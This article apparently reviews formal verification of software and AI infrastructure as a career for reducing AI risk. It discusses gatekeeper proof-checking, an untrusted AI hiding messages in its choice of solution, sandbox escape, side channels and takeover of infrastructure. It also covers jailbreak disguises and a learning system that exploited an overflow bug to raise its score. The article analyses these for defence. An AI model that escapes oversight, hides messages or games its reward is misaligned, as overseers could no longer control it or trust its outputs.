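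Google's Anneal is a tool for proving properties of Rust programs in Lean. Verus, which Amazon uses, also verifies Rust, but its trusted base is large. According to an estimate in slides from the Topos Institute, Verus, its solver, the Rust compiler and the libraries together come to at least two million lines of code. Using Lean replaces the solver with a small kernel. However, any Lean proof about a Rust program depends on an accurate translation of the program into Lean, because if the translation is wrong, the proof is valid only for a different program.

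In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of RAND's study of verified AI infrastructure, gave each of three achievements a more than 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027: verified versions of the C compilers clang and gcc, a Linux kernel free of memory errors, and a fully verified chip.

The prediction about compilers looks like the safest of these, because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler. The prediction about Linux looks riskier. At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, verifying 20 million lines would take about 46,000 person-years, so the forecast depends on almost complete automation. The 123 libraries make that plausible for single-threaded code, but Linux runs on many processor cores at once, and the Anthropic project left out code that does.

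Irving cautions that if an AI writes thousands of lines of definitions for a specification and nobody checks them, a valid proof could miss real faults. This matters more for some targets than for others. "No memory errors" means much the same for every program, but a verified C compiler needs a formal account of the whole C language, and a verified chip needs a formal account of its whole instruction manual.

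### How specifications written by AI go wrong

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, who asked AI models to translate mathematical statements into Lean, including some that were deliberately wrong. One of the wrong statements was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). A model called Kimina translated it but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

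All the specialised translation models in that benchmark made silent corrections of this kind. The models that best translated true statements made them most often, which is worrying because a user would naturally choose those models. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

With software, a formal model may also describe a different program from the one being verified. Researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. Claude returned what was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on matching the code.

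A second AI can catch some of these mistakes, but not reliably. In tests with Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code into a formal model by fixed rules instead of asking a language model to interpret it. Developers can then correct a faulty rule once and repair every translation that used it. They can also check the model by running it and the real program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which takes few resources.

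Unreviewed formal models can still be useful for finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise one of Anthropic's software toolkits and got 16 sets of code changes that fixed real bugs. Each fix is valuable even if the formal model was wrong. But a programmer who wants to rely on the code having no bugs needs a model and specification that somebody has checked.

### Most software has no specification to verify

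Mike Dodds, a formal-methods specialist, makes a more basic objection in Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (June 2025). He imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it delivers a formally verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. This would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it. Humanity would probably fail if the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, because nobody can formally define what a web browser is.

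Dodds suggests five marks of a useful specification:

- It uses fairly simple mathematics.
- It helps people to reason about the system.
- It describes behaviour at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world.
- Designers and users agree on it.
- It changes little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and microkernels have these features and are the field's success stories. Dodds thinks they are a tiny and unrepresentative niche. Elsewhere, descriptions of what a system should do are spread over manuals, slide decks, tests and stories about what users want. An old system's only complete specification may be its current behavior. Dodds believes nobody could write a precise and coherent specification for many of these systems, even with unlimited time.

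This argument is convincing for full correctness, but it is much less of an obstacle to proving one useful property. Nobody can specify everything a browser should do, but "no web page can make it write outside its own memory" is precise, and users would agree with it. Anthropic and Theorem avoided Dodds's problem this way when they took their specifications from tests. Dodds accepts that such partial specifications are valuable and gives ordinary Rust's memory-safety guarantee as an example.

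Dodds also hypothesises that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". AI has since made it far cheaper, so if this is right, there should be rapid progress on compilers, kernels and cryptography, and little on systems that nobody can specify. The results of 2026 fit this prediction well. Much of the infrastructure that protects AI models is in the first group, but nobody can specify what a chatbot's advice should be.

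### Lahiri's programme for formalising intent

Many programs lie between these extremes. Their users know roughly what they want but haven't said it precisely. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and proposes a research programme to narrow it. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, wants AI to turn informal requests into specifications that a computer can check.

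Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Most language models write code that keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The request can be made precise with different amounts of effort:

| Form of specification | Example for the second meaning | How to check it |
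|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 3, 4] | Run the program on that list |
| Code contract | The program raises an error if its output contains a number that occurs twice in the input | Check the condition on every run |
| Logical contract | For every list, the output contains exactly the numbers that occur once | Prove it with a tool such as Dafny or Verus |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a notation designed for this kind of task | A verified tool generates the code |

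Lahiri's group built TiCoder for the first level. It generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and has the user say whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In an experiment with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The sample was small and the tasks were short benchmark problems, but the effect was large, and the developers didn't have to learn any logic.

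A harder problem is how to judge a specification when the only full account of what the user wants is in the user's head. Lahiri uses example inputs and outputs to measure two things. A specification is sound if it accepts the correct output in every example. Its completeness is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects:

> completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

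Even a specialist's short example can have a loophole that a simple mechanical check can find. Lahiri's condition for the duplicates example requires that every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring once in the input is in the output. Of the four wrong outputs [], [1, 3], [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 1, 3, 4], it rejects the first three but accepts the fourth, because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the output. Its completeness on these examples is therefore 75%.

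On a larger set of specifications, automated checks of this kind found three that expert reviewers had mislabelled and two with copying errors. One of the mislabelled specifications described the elements that two lists have in common. The experts had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Newcomers make the same mistake with the sorting function.

AI-written specifications already catch some real bugs. On a benchmark of bugs from large Java projects, conditions written by language models exposed one bug in eight. 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network message formats into formal specifications, from which a verified tool generated the parsers. Parsers are the kind of program that Dodds considers easy to specify.

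Most of this evidence comes from small, self-contained problems. Several of the seven open problems Lahiri lists come from the way people develop real software. Programmers mostly change existing code, so a specification has to capture what should change and what should stay the same. Many programs wait for events or run several tasks at once, and it isn't obvious what a condition on their "output" would be. Users will also answer only a limited number of questions, so a tool has to choose the ones that prevent the most bugs.

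### Replacing a neural network with verified code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a more radical use of AI-written proofs. Neural networks learn well from data, which ordinary code can't do by itself, but they are hard to verify. Developers would train a network and use AI to work out what it had learned. The AI would then rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code, which is easier to verify, and include a proof. Developers would run the code and discard the network.

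Anyone who notices that the two-input network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) computes the distance between two numbers can easily replace it with |x1 − x2| and prove that the two agree on every input. The transformers in the compact-proofs experiments learned to find the largest of several numbers, which a few lines of code can do without error.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised at MIT, measures how well language models can turn a specification into Lean code with a proof, and develops a better way to search for solutions. The field is advancing quickly on this part of the problem. Extracting the knowledge from the network and specifying what the new code should do are much harder.

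Extraction is easier than compact proofs in one way, because a replacement program can leave out the network's small, patternless effects if it works well without them. But much of a large language model's useful knowledge may consist of such effects. There may be no short program that recognises cats or writes good prose. In that case, an AI might produce millions of lines of rules and constants that are as hard to understand as the original weights.

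Nobody has a specification for "this image contains a cat", so there would be little to prove about code that recognises cats. The AI could prove that the code behaves like the network, but then the code would repeat the network's mistakes. It could also prove that the code never crashes or opens a network connection. Such a proof would be useful, but it doesn't require replacing the network, since Kang's group has already proved similar facts about an unmodified program that runs Llama 2.

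The Anthropic project also included an experiment with ordinary software, in which Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved with Verus that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that this description was accurate, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences all came from known edge cases.

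Python is a favourable case because people designed it and CPython's code is readable, whereas a neural network has neither advantage. The proposal therefore seems most promising for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where engineers can specify what the replacement should do. For language models, it remains a research idea that has not been demonstrated at anything close to the necessary scale.

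### The tasks that AI has taken over

AI now does most of the work that people in this field used to do: writing proof steps, finding loop invariants and other hints, and repairing proofs that fail. The change was fast. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The developers wrote it by hand in July 2025 because AI agents were still poor at Rocq, and it took four person-weeks. They now think agents could do more than 95% of it.

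Other comparisons also show AI saving labor. In February 2026, Theorem translated all 1,276 statements in a Software Foundations textbook from Rocq to Lean in about two person-days, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an AI-written compiler proof that took about 96 hours, while a comparable one took months by hand. Theorem sells this technology and made the 2.75-year estimate itself, so its ratio of 350 to 1 deserves some caution. But the labor saving is clear, and a person whose main skill is writing proof scripts now competes directly with software that costs much less.

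### The tasks that remain, and how long they may last

Four kinds of work still depend heavily on people. They differ in how easily a computer can check the result, which is probably the best guide to how soon AI will take them over. Proof-writing was automated quickly partly because the checker gives immediate and reliable feedback.

**Modelling languages and hardware** will probably be automated first. Every proof about machine code needs a formal model of the chip, and some important models are still missing or new. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions a start-up, SF-Tensor, that is formalising Nvidia's PTX language in Lean to verify GPU programs. Engineers can run the same instructions on the model and on a real chip and compare the results, and an AI can learn from the differences just as it learns from the errors a proof checker reports. Choosing what to leave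 out of the model is harder to automate, because comparing outputs won't reveal that the model should have included timing or power use.

**Keeping the trusted base small** partly involves finding bugs, which AI also does well. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof depended on the runtime being correct. AI can help find and fix such faults, and can move proofs down to machine code. People still have to decide which assumptions to accept.

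**Auditing specifications** looks safer for now, because many AI-written specifications are unfaithful and AI judges miss many errors. An auditor checks whether the assumptions can ever be true, writes incorrect programs that the specification should reject, and compares the formal text with what users expect. However, the automated checks in Lahiri's work already catch mistakes that experts overlook. Such checks will probably take over routine auditing and leave people to handle disagreements about meaning.

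**Choosing properties** is likely to last longest, because it depends on what people want. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs share. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, what should happen if memory runs out, and which operations must never be interrupted. An AI can list the options and explain their consequences, but the choice depends on how people will use the queue and which failures they can tolerate.

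This last task may not create many jobs for formal verification specialists, though. TiCoder's users answered simple questions about examples and needed no training in logic. If such tools improve, security engineers and product designers could make many of these choices themselves. The specialists who remain useful will probably also know a domain, such as operating systems or cryptography, well enough to notice a missing requirement.

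Nobody has good evidence for exact dates. As of autumn 2026, the strongest projects still involved people at these points. A person guided the specifications for Signal, and Leip's team combined AI models with expert guidance. The Computing Community Consortium's *Beyond Code Engineering Trustworthy Software Systems with AI at Scale* (2026) likewise treats capturing what users intend as an open research problem. But Category's four-week proof went from manual work to work done mostly by agents in little more than a year, so anyone starting a four-year doctorate now should expect the division of work to change again before they finish.

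## How strong the case for impact is

AI now writes most proofs, so the case for this career depends on the work that people still do, mainly choosing what to verify and getting others to use it. Five questions help to judge whether that work has a high impact:

1. Would the harm come from a mistake in the implementation, which a proof could rule out?
2. Can anyone write down the property that would prevent it?
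3. Will the people who run AI systems adopt the verified version?
4. Would someone else do the work anyway?
5. What else could this person do with the same years?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is clearly no, the work is nearly worthless, however good the other answers are. The answers to the last two determine how much of the benefit depends on one person's choice of career.

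### The 80,000 Hours review and Dougherty's estimate

In June 2020, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours listed formal verification among promising careers outside the organisation's priority paths. Koehler suggested that it might help with the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers might build AI systems with provable properties, or use proof assistants to generate programs that solve part of the problem.

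The current review keeps only the second idea and adds that someone would first have to specify the sub-problems correctly. 80,000 Hours calls the review a "shallow investigation", for which its staff interviewed several experts and spent at least half a day reading. In January 2026 the organisation still described proof assistants as "not well-developed", which is now plainly out of date. The "under-researched" label therefore reflects how little 80,000 Hours has looked into this path, rather than a considered judgement against it.

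In a more detailed assessment, *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, Quinn Dougherty (2021) asked whether someone who builds verification tools, mainly proof assistants, could help prevent an existential catastrophe from AI. Dougherty estimated a probability of between two thirds and three quarters that they could not. But a one-in-four chance of helping can still justify a career if success would matter enough. Dougherty also deliberately left out careers in information security, which now look like the best use of these skills.

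### Bugs or bad goals

Critics of the 2020 listing argued that formal verification catches bugs in how an idea is implemented, and that such bugs aren't the core of AI risk. If a training method gives an AI the wrong goals, it will still do so when implemented perfectly. One critic struggled to think of any bug that would turn an otherwise safe AI against people. Even if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training encouraged the worst behaviour, developers would probably notice long before the system became dangerous.

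Dougherty found a similar reason for doubt in the field's history. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, recalled in 1995 that researchers had once expected programmers to welcome proofs as programs became larger and more critical. Programs did become larger and more critical, but their failures nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. Hoare concluded that the world "does not suffer significantly" from the kind of problem the research was meant to solve. Many of the failures he described were in the world-specification gap.

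A commenter on Dougherty's post gave a good reason why this may no longer hold. Most users aren't trying to break a program, so a bug in a rare case seldom matters, but a learning system will exploit any error that raises its score. In the commenter's example, an AI was learning to land a simulated aircraft on a carrier. Because of an overflow error, in which a number grows too large for the computer to store, it learned to crash into the deck at very high speed.

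The critics are right about an AI's goals, but their argument is much weaker for theft of model weights or an AI agent escaping its sandbox. Those harms can start with a single implementation bug, and AI helps attackers search for rare bugs faster.

### Whether anyone can specify safety

Dougherty distinguished three possibilities for AI safety as a whole:

- Formally specifiable safety: someone will eventually define safe behaviour in a form that a computer can check.
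- Informally specifiable safety: someone will define it in mathematics or philosophy, but verification tools won't be able to use the definition without an impractical amount of work.
- Nonspecifiable safety: nobody will ever write it down.

People could prove that an AI is safe only if safety can be formally specified. Dougherty leaned towards thinking it can't be, partly because of how an AI disaster might happen. If the disaster came from the accumulated effects of many systems that each pursue slightly wrong ends, implementing those systems more precisely might not prevent it. Precision would matter more if a single error could be fatal. Dougherty wanted supporters to describe a disaster in which the outcome depended on whether a program had a certificate.

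Dougherty also examined Stuart Russell's proposal for "provably beneficial" AI in his book *Human Compatible*. Russell wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. He sketches a theorem that such a machine would, with very high probability, act almost as well as any machine could. Someone would still have to decide how high the probability must be, and Dougherty found no account of how programmers would connect the theorem to real code. Dougherty concluded that the proposal offered no path to impact for a verification expert.

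Dougherty thought the difference between informally and formally specifiable problems might depend on the available tools. If so, AI-written proofs may make some informally specifiable problems formally specifiable. They don't help if nobody can define safety, but engineers can verify a component, such as the isolation between two customers of an AI service, without that definition.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections and the replies

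Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing library that about a million developers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports verification as part of a mixed approach but raises three objections to the larger claims for it.

One objection to formal verification is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for the tools. Nora Ammann largely agrees, but gives a good reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*: the framework doesn't need proofs about the large model. In a comment on that post, Steve Omohundro explains that a gatekeeper would instead check a proof that the model supplies with each solution.

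If thousands of programs meet a specification, an untrusted AI could still hide a message in its choice of which one to give. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A looser rule that allowed 1,024 solutions would let it convey about ten bits. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such a requirement. It is probably small, because most tasks have more than one acceptable answer. A list of numbers has only one sorted order, but many programs can sort it, and a business plan has no single correct answer.

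Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even after proving something about a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches a partly unknown reality. This objection is strong outside well-understood engineered systems. Hatfield-Dodds adds that advocates restrict themselves to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when they argue that guarantees are important. Anyone considering a job in this field can check whether the system the team can verify is also the one whose failure would be serious. Isolation software for AI servers passes this test more easily than a certified model of motorway traffic.

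In the discussion of Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. Since then, teams have verified important software such as Signal's protocol, but ARIA has cancelled its planned large test of AI controllers. The criticism is therefore out of date for software but still reasonable for powerful AI in the physical world.

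The remaining objection is that verified software can't replace work on AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform ordinary code at the tasks it does best. And an AI designed only as a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it for the best action and runs its answers in a loop. Omohundro answers that developers can keep machine learning if the AI accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs. Omohundro thinks this would work for any problem people want solved. That is too optimistic, because most problems have no formal statement. But Omohundro points out that small models on phones may soon be powerful enough to cause harm. Nobody could control all of these models, so society would need infrastructure that the models can't subvert.

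Hatfield-Dodds would welcome better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda", then clarified that it could be part of one. Another commenter tied security to AI safety more directly. If a developer has a well-aligned AI that could help slow a dangerous race, a rival state that steals a copy can use it to speed the race up. Better security could prevent the theft, although it wouldn't make an AI aligned.

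### Dougherty's later view: one layer of defence

Three years after the 2021 post, Dougherty called their opinion "too confused and nuanced to write about", but it has since become clearer. Dougherty wants to verify the infrastructure around a network, not to write human values into a specification and prove that the network satisfies them. Dougherty mostly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds's talk but still works in the field, because the talk doesn't address this reason for doing so.

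Dougherty compares verification to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every defence has holes, but several layers together can stop an attack if their holes don't line up. For example, if three layers each independently miss 10% of attacks, only 0.1% get past all three. If the layers share a weakness, such as a password that opens all of them, 10% could still get through. A verified component therefore adds most when its weaknesses differ from those of the other layers.

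One use of this approach is to secure infrastructure such as the power grid far more thoroughly than ordinary crime would justify, which would make it harder for an AI that escaped from its developer to take over. Another is to let an AI run code only after the AI proves that the code meets its overseers' specification. This relies on AI becoming extremely good at proofs before it becomes powerful enough to escape. Dougherty is betting on that order, and progress in 2026 makes it look likely that AI will become that good at proofs.

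Dougherty still expects that a vastly superhuman AI could escape through side channels. Ammann similarly limits the framework to AI that is too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physics. Under these assumptions, verification could give people more time, but they would still have to solve alignment.

### What NIST's proof implies

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. This result has little bearing on formal verification of particular programs.

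The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument has four steps:

1. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
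2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. The statement must therefore be true for some of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. This search program is short, because storing n takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits if n is a million). For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt, it would disprove the statement that the checker had just accepted. So a reliable checker can never accept such a statement, even when it is true.

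The unprovable truth is about the length of the shortest program that produces the prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. So the theorem alone doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that, for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is finite and no prompt can evade it.

The paper also makes a stronger, more practical argument that attackers can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, such as role-play, poetry, pictures made of text characters, or a conversation that escalates gradually. Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a proof that a chatbot will refuse every harmful request.

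A verification engineer usually needs to prove one property of one program, and Gödel's 1931 theorem didn't stop the seL4 team from doing that. Kang's proof that a language-model program can't write files holds for every prompt, including one that gets past all the guardrails. NIST recommends constant searches for new attacks, regular updates, and systems that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Verified isolation can help limit that damage.

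### Whether anyone will adopt the result

Dougherty illustrated the problem of adoption with a story set in 2045. Researchers solve important parts of alignment in about 2035 with a new training method, and companies start selling products that use it within a few years. In 2043, someone publishes a formal specification of the method and shows how to certify software that uses it. By then, unverified versions are in use throughout the economy, and the industry never agrees on a standard. If the specification had appeared in 2036, a standards body could have acted before the products went on sale. A verification expert can do excellent work and still have no effect because it comes too late.

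Dougherty has also compared the blockchain Ethereum with Cardano, which a splinter group built to suit formal verification. Ethereum grew quickly despite hacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Cardano hasn't overtaken it. Ethereum's head start could explain this, so the comparison is weak evidence, but better proofs don't guarantee more users.

In December 2025, Kleppmann observed that engineers in industry rarely use formal methods, even for medical devices and aircraft, and blamed the difficulty of writing proofs. That difficulty is now much less of an obstacle. Amazon already runs verified code in a service it sells, so companies will adopt proofs that protect something valuable. Proofs that require companies to freeze their software or drop features will probably remain unpopular.

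Other ways of checking a specification are easier to adopt than proof. A testing researcher who replied to Dougherty's 2021 post pointed out that developers use advanced testing tools, including on the machine-learning library PyTorch. Writing down a safety property clarifies what the developers want, and a computer can then search for counterexamples even if nobody attempts a proof. Another commenter said that Amazon pays engineers to write designs in TLA+, a specification language, and check them for faults without verifying the final code. Someone who is good at specifications can therefore be useful to teams that never finish a proof.

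### Whether altruists are needed

Some important jobs don't need altruists, because pay and prestige already attract enough good people. In a 2021 analysis, Dougherty argued that whether formal verification needs altruists depends on regulation. If regulators set strict standards and enforce them, companies will pay for the work, and altruists needn't do it themselves. If the standards are weak or missing, altruists could build tools that the market neglects and campaign for stronger rules. But if powerful AI arrives while there is still little regulation, Dougherty expected verification to have no influence. An altruist, especially one who thinks carefully about worst cases, might do the most good by helping to write the standards.

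The market has since become much more interested. Dougherty, in the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026), describes investors pressing AI mathematics companies to start generating software. Dougherty narrowed the newsletter to AI security because so much was appearing on secure program generation. *How to solve secure program synthesis*, which Dougherty co-wrote, cautions that mathematical proofs differ from proofs about software. Commercial work on AI mathematicians may therefore leave some needs unmet, though Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that much of the ability carries over to software.

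Altruists now seem least needed to work on general proof tools and features customers already demand. They are more likely to add something by writing specifications that address AI-specific dangers (for example, by limiting what an agent can send out of a data centre) or by auditing companies' claims. Companies have little incentive to reveal that their own specifications are weak. In a late-2025 issue of the newsletter, Dougherty announced a grant for communications and strategy on AI security, so at least one funder sees a gap. RAND's expert study of verified AI infrastructure suggests a similar niche. A particular job may still not need an altruist, so candidates should ask who would do the work if they turned it down.

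### What else the person could do

A commenter on Dougherty's 2021 post had worked on machine learning for formal verification before moving to alignment. The commenter thought most altruists who would be good at verification should work on alignment directly, because they would be nearly as good at it and would have more impact. The commenter added that this might change if many more people entered theoretical alignment research. Critics of the 2020 listing similarly said that someone who wants to improve cybersecurity should perhaps just become a cybersecurity expert.

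The 2025 survey by IAPS offers some evidence on the alternatives. The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 rated areas they knew from a list of 105. They scored two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings:

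| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 15 |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.2 | 34 |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.7 | 41 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.8 | 54 |
| Control theory in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.0 | 72 |

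Formal verification came 54th, mainly because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Its exact rank means little, because only eleven people rated it and some higher-ranked areas had just three or four raters. If AI-written proofs have since raised its tractability to 4 and nothing else has changed, the product would be 15.3, enough to put formal verification in the top half of the list.

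The survey treats data centre security and supply-chain integrity as separate areas, although verification can contribute to both. Its low score for "formal verification of AI systems" therefore doesn't settle the value of verifying infrastructure. The survey is better evidence that monitoring AI agents is a strong alternative for someone who would be equally good at verification and monitoring.

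### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a programmer is choosing between verifying software that protects AI models and joining a team that monitors AI agents. All the numbers here are invented. Let 100 units be the value of eliminating the risk that a hostile state steals a leading model. The programmer estimates that 40% of this risk comes from bugs in software that a proof could cover. There is an 80% chance that the team can specify and prove the right property, a 30% chance that AI companies adopt the result, and a 25% chance that nobody else would have done the work in time. The expected value is

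> 100 × 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 2.4 units

A similar estimate gives the monitoring job 3.6 units, so the programmer should choose monitoring. To match it, verification would have to be worth 1.5 times as much. The table shows how far each assumption would have to change by itself:

| Assumption | Estimate | Needed to match monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk from bugs a proof could cover | 40% | 60% |
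| Chance that the team specifies and proves the property | 80% | 120%, which is impossible |
| Chance that companies adopt the result | 30% | 45% |
| Chance that nobody else would have done the work | 25% | 37.5% |

Even a perfect AI prover wouldn't change the decision, because raising the chance of a successful proof to 100% increases the value to only 3.0 units. Better provers could make the job less valuable, because they also make it easier for someone else to do the work.

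Work that is more likely to be adopted can be less likely to need an altruist. Suppose a large company already wants the proof, so the chance of adoption is 90%. If the programmer said no, the company would probably hire another good engineer, so the chance that nobody else would do the work may be only 10%. The job is then worth 2.9 units, still less than monitoring. Now suppose the programmer finds a neglected problem, where the chance of adoption is still 30% but the chance that nobody else would do the work is 50%. That job is worth 4.8 units, which makes verification the better choice.

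Personal fit could also reverse the decision. If the programmer would achieve more than 1.5 times as much as an average candidate in verification, but would be average at monitoring, verification would be the better choice even with the original estimates. The commenter who recommended alignment assumed that people good at one would be nearly as good at the other. A few months on a small project in each field would test that assumption better than more estimates.

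## Who employs people for this work

Most verification jobs advertised in 2026 involve proofs about software or chips. Very few involve proofs about trained networks, so people who want that work will mostly find it at universities and aerospace companies. In a comparison like the programmer's, the choice of employer also affects how likely anyone is to use the result and how likely it is that someone else would have done the work anyway.

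Searching job boards for "formal verification" misses some good posts, because AI companies often do this work inside their security teams.

### Anthropic's security teams

Anthropic reports that its Frontier Red Team and Theorem carried out the proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The company has also sought formal-methods specialists for Security Labs, a team that tries out ambitious ways to protect its models. One project listed in its June 2026 vacancy for a *Security Labs Engineer* is to compile a program for AI chips in small steps, with a machine-checked proof that each step preserves the program's behaviour. If an attacker tampered with the compiler so that a step changed what the program does, the proof for that step would fail. Such proofs could cover some of the translation that TensorLean's proofs assume is correct.

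Anthropic has advertised for strong programmers with deep knowledge of a field that most engineers never work in, such as formal methods, cryptography or hardware security. An earlier version of the vacancy required at least seven years of experience and didn't mention formal methods. By June the company cared more about what applicants had built than about their years of experience, and it was still looking for people with this background in July.

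Anthropic warns applicants to be comfortable with a project success rate of 30%. If projects succeed independently at that rate, an engineer who finishes six short ones in a year has an 88% chance of at least one success. In the earlier version, projects were to last about six months, so an engineer who finished two in a year would have a 51% chance. A success matters only if another team takes over the result, so Anthropic wants engineers to find that team while still building the project.

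The best argument for this job is that Anthropic, whose models are obvious targets for theft, can put a good result straight into use. But Anthropic is building the powerful AI that many people in this field worry about, and one security engineer has little say in how fast it does so. Security Labs is also an experiment, so the team may not last.

### Start-ups that build proof-writing AI

Theorem's founders, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, also worked on the compact-proofs paper. In May 2026, *Jobs at Theorem*, a page run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, listed the company as having four people. Two of its four vacancies were open to new graduates and offered $150,000 to $250,000. The other two offered $300,000 to $500,000 for people with at least three years' experience. Theorem's own *Join Us* page gave a single range of $200,000 to $500,000 plus shares that month, so applicants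 should ask which figures apply. At a company this small, a new graduate could influence what gets proved, but would have little job security if the money ran out.

Harmonic began with AI for mathematics. Its Aristotle system can now also verify programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, a hardware description language, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story from October 2026. Harmonic's *Aristotle* cites a bug that appeared 110,000 clock cycles into a run of a design by the chip company Tensordyne.

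In August, Harmonic (2026) advertised for a formal verification engineer, a job close to the work that AI hasn't taken over. The engineer finds out what a customer needs, turns it into precise properties, uses Aristotle to search for proofs and works out why some of them fail. Applicants need a relevant degree or equivalent experience, and practical skill with at least one proof assistant. Harmonic's *The future of software is verified* still listed the job among nine openings on 23 November. The job would quickly teach someone a lot about specifications, but customers choose which systems to verify, and few of those may matter for AI risk.

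Axiom is further from safety work. Axiom's *The mathematician's toolbox* describes a service that checks Lean proofs in bulk. The company uses this service to train its own models, one of which solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. On 24 November 2026, Axiom's *An exercise for the reader* listed openings for technical staff in five locations and technical interns in two, and formal methods was one of the backgrounds the company wanted. Axiom is a good place to learn how AI provers work, but any benefit for safety is indirect.

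Two newer companies focus on software:

- &Truth came out of secrecy on 29 October 2026 with $70 million. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names its founders as Clark Barrett of Stanford, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore and the former investment executive Chris Hsu. Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer who joined as "Chief Lean Officer", announced that it was hiring.
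- Sequent, a London company, raised $2.2 million in November 2026. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that its technology chief, Ramana Kumar, used to research AI safety at Google DeepMind. Its first paying customer is a cryptocurrency exchange, for which it proved a limit on how much any user can take from depositors.

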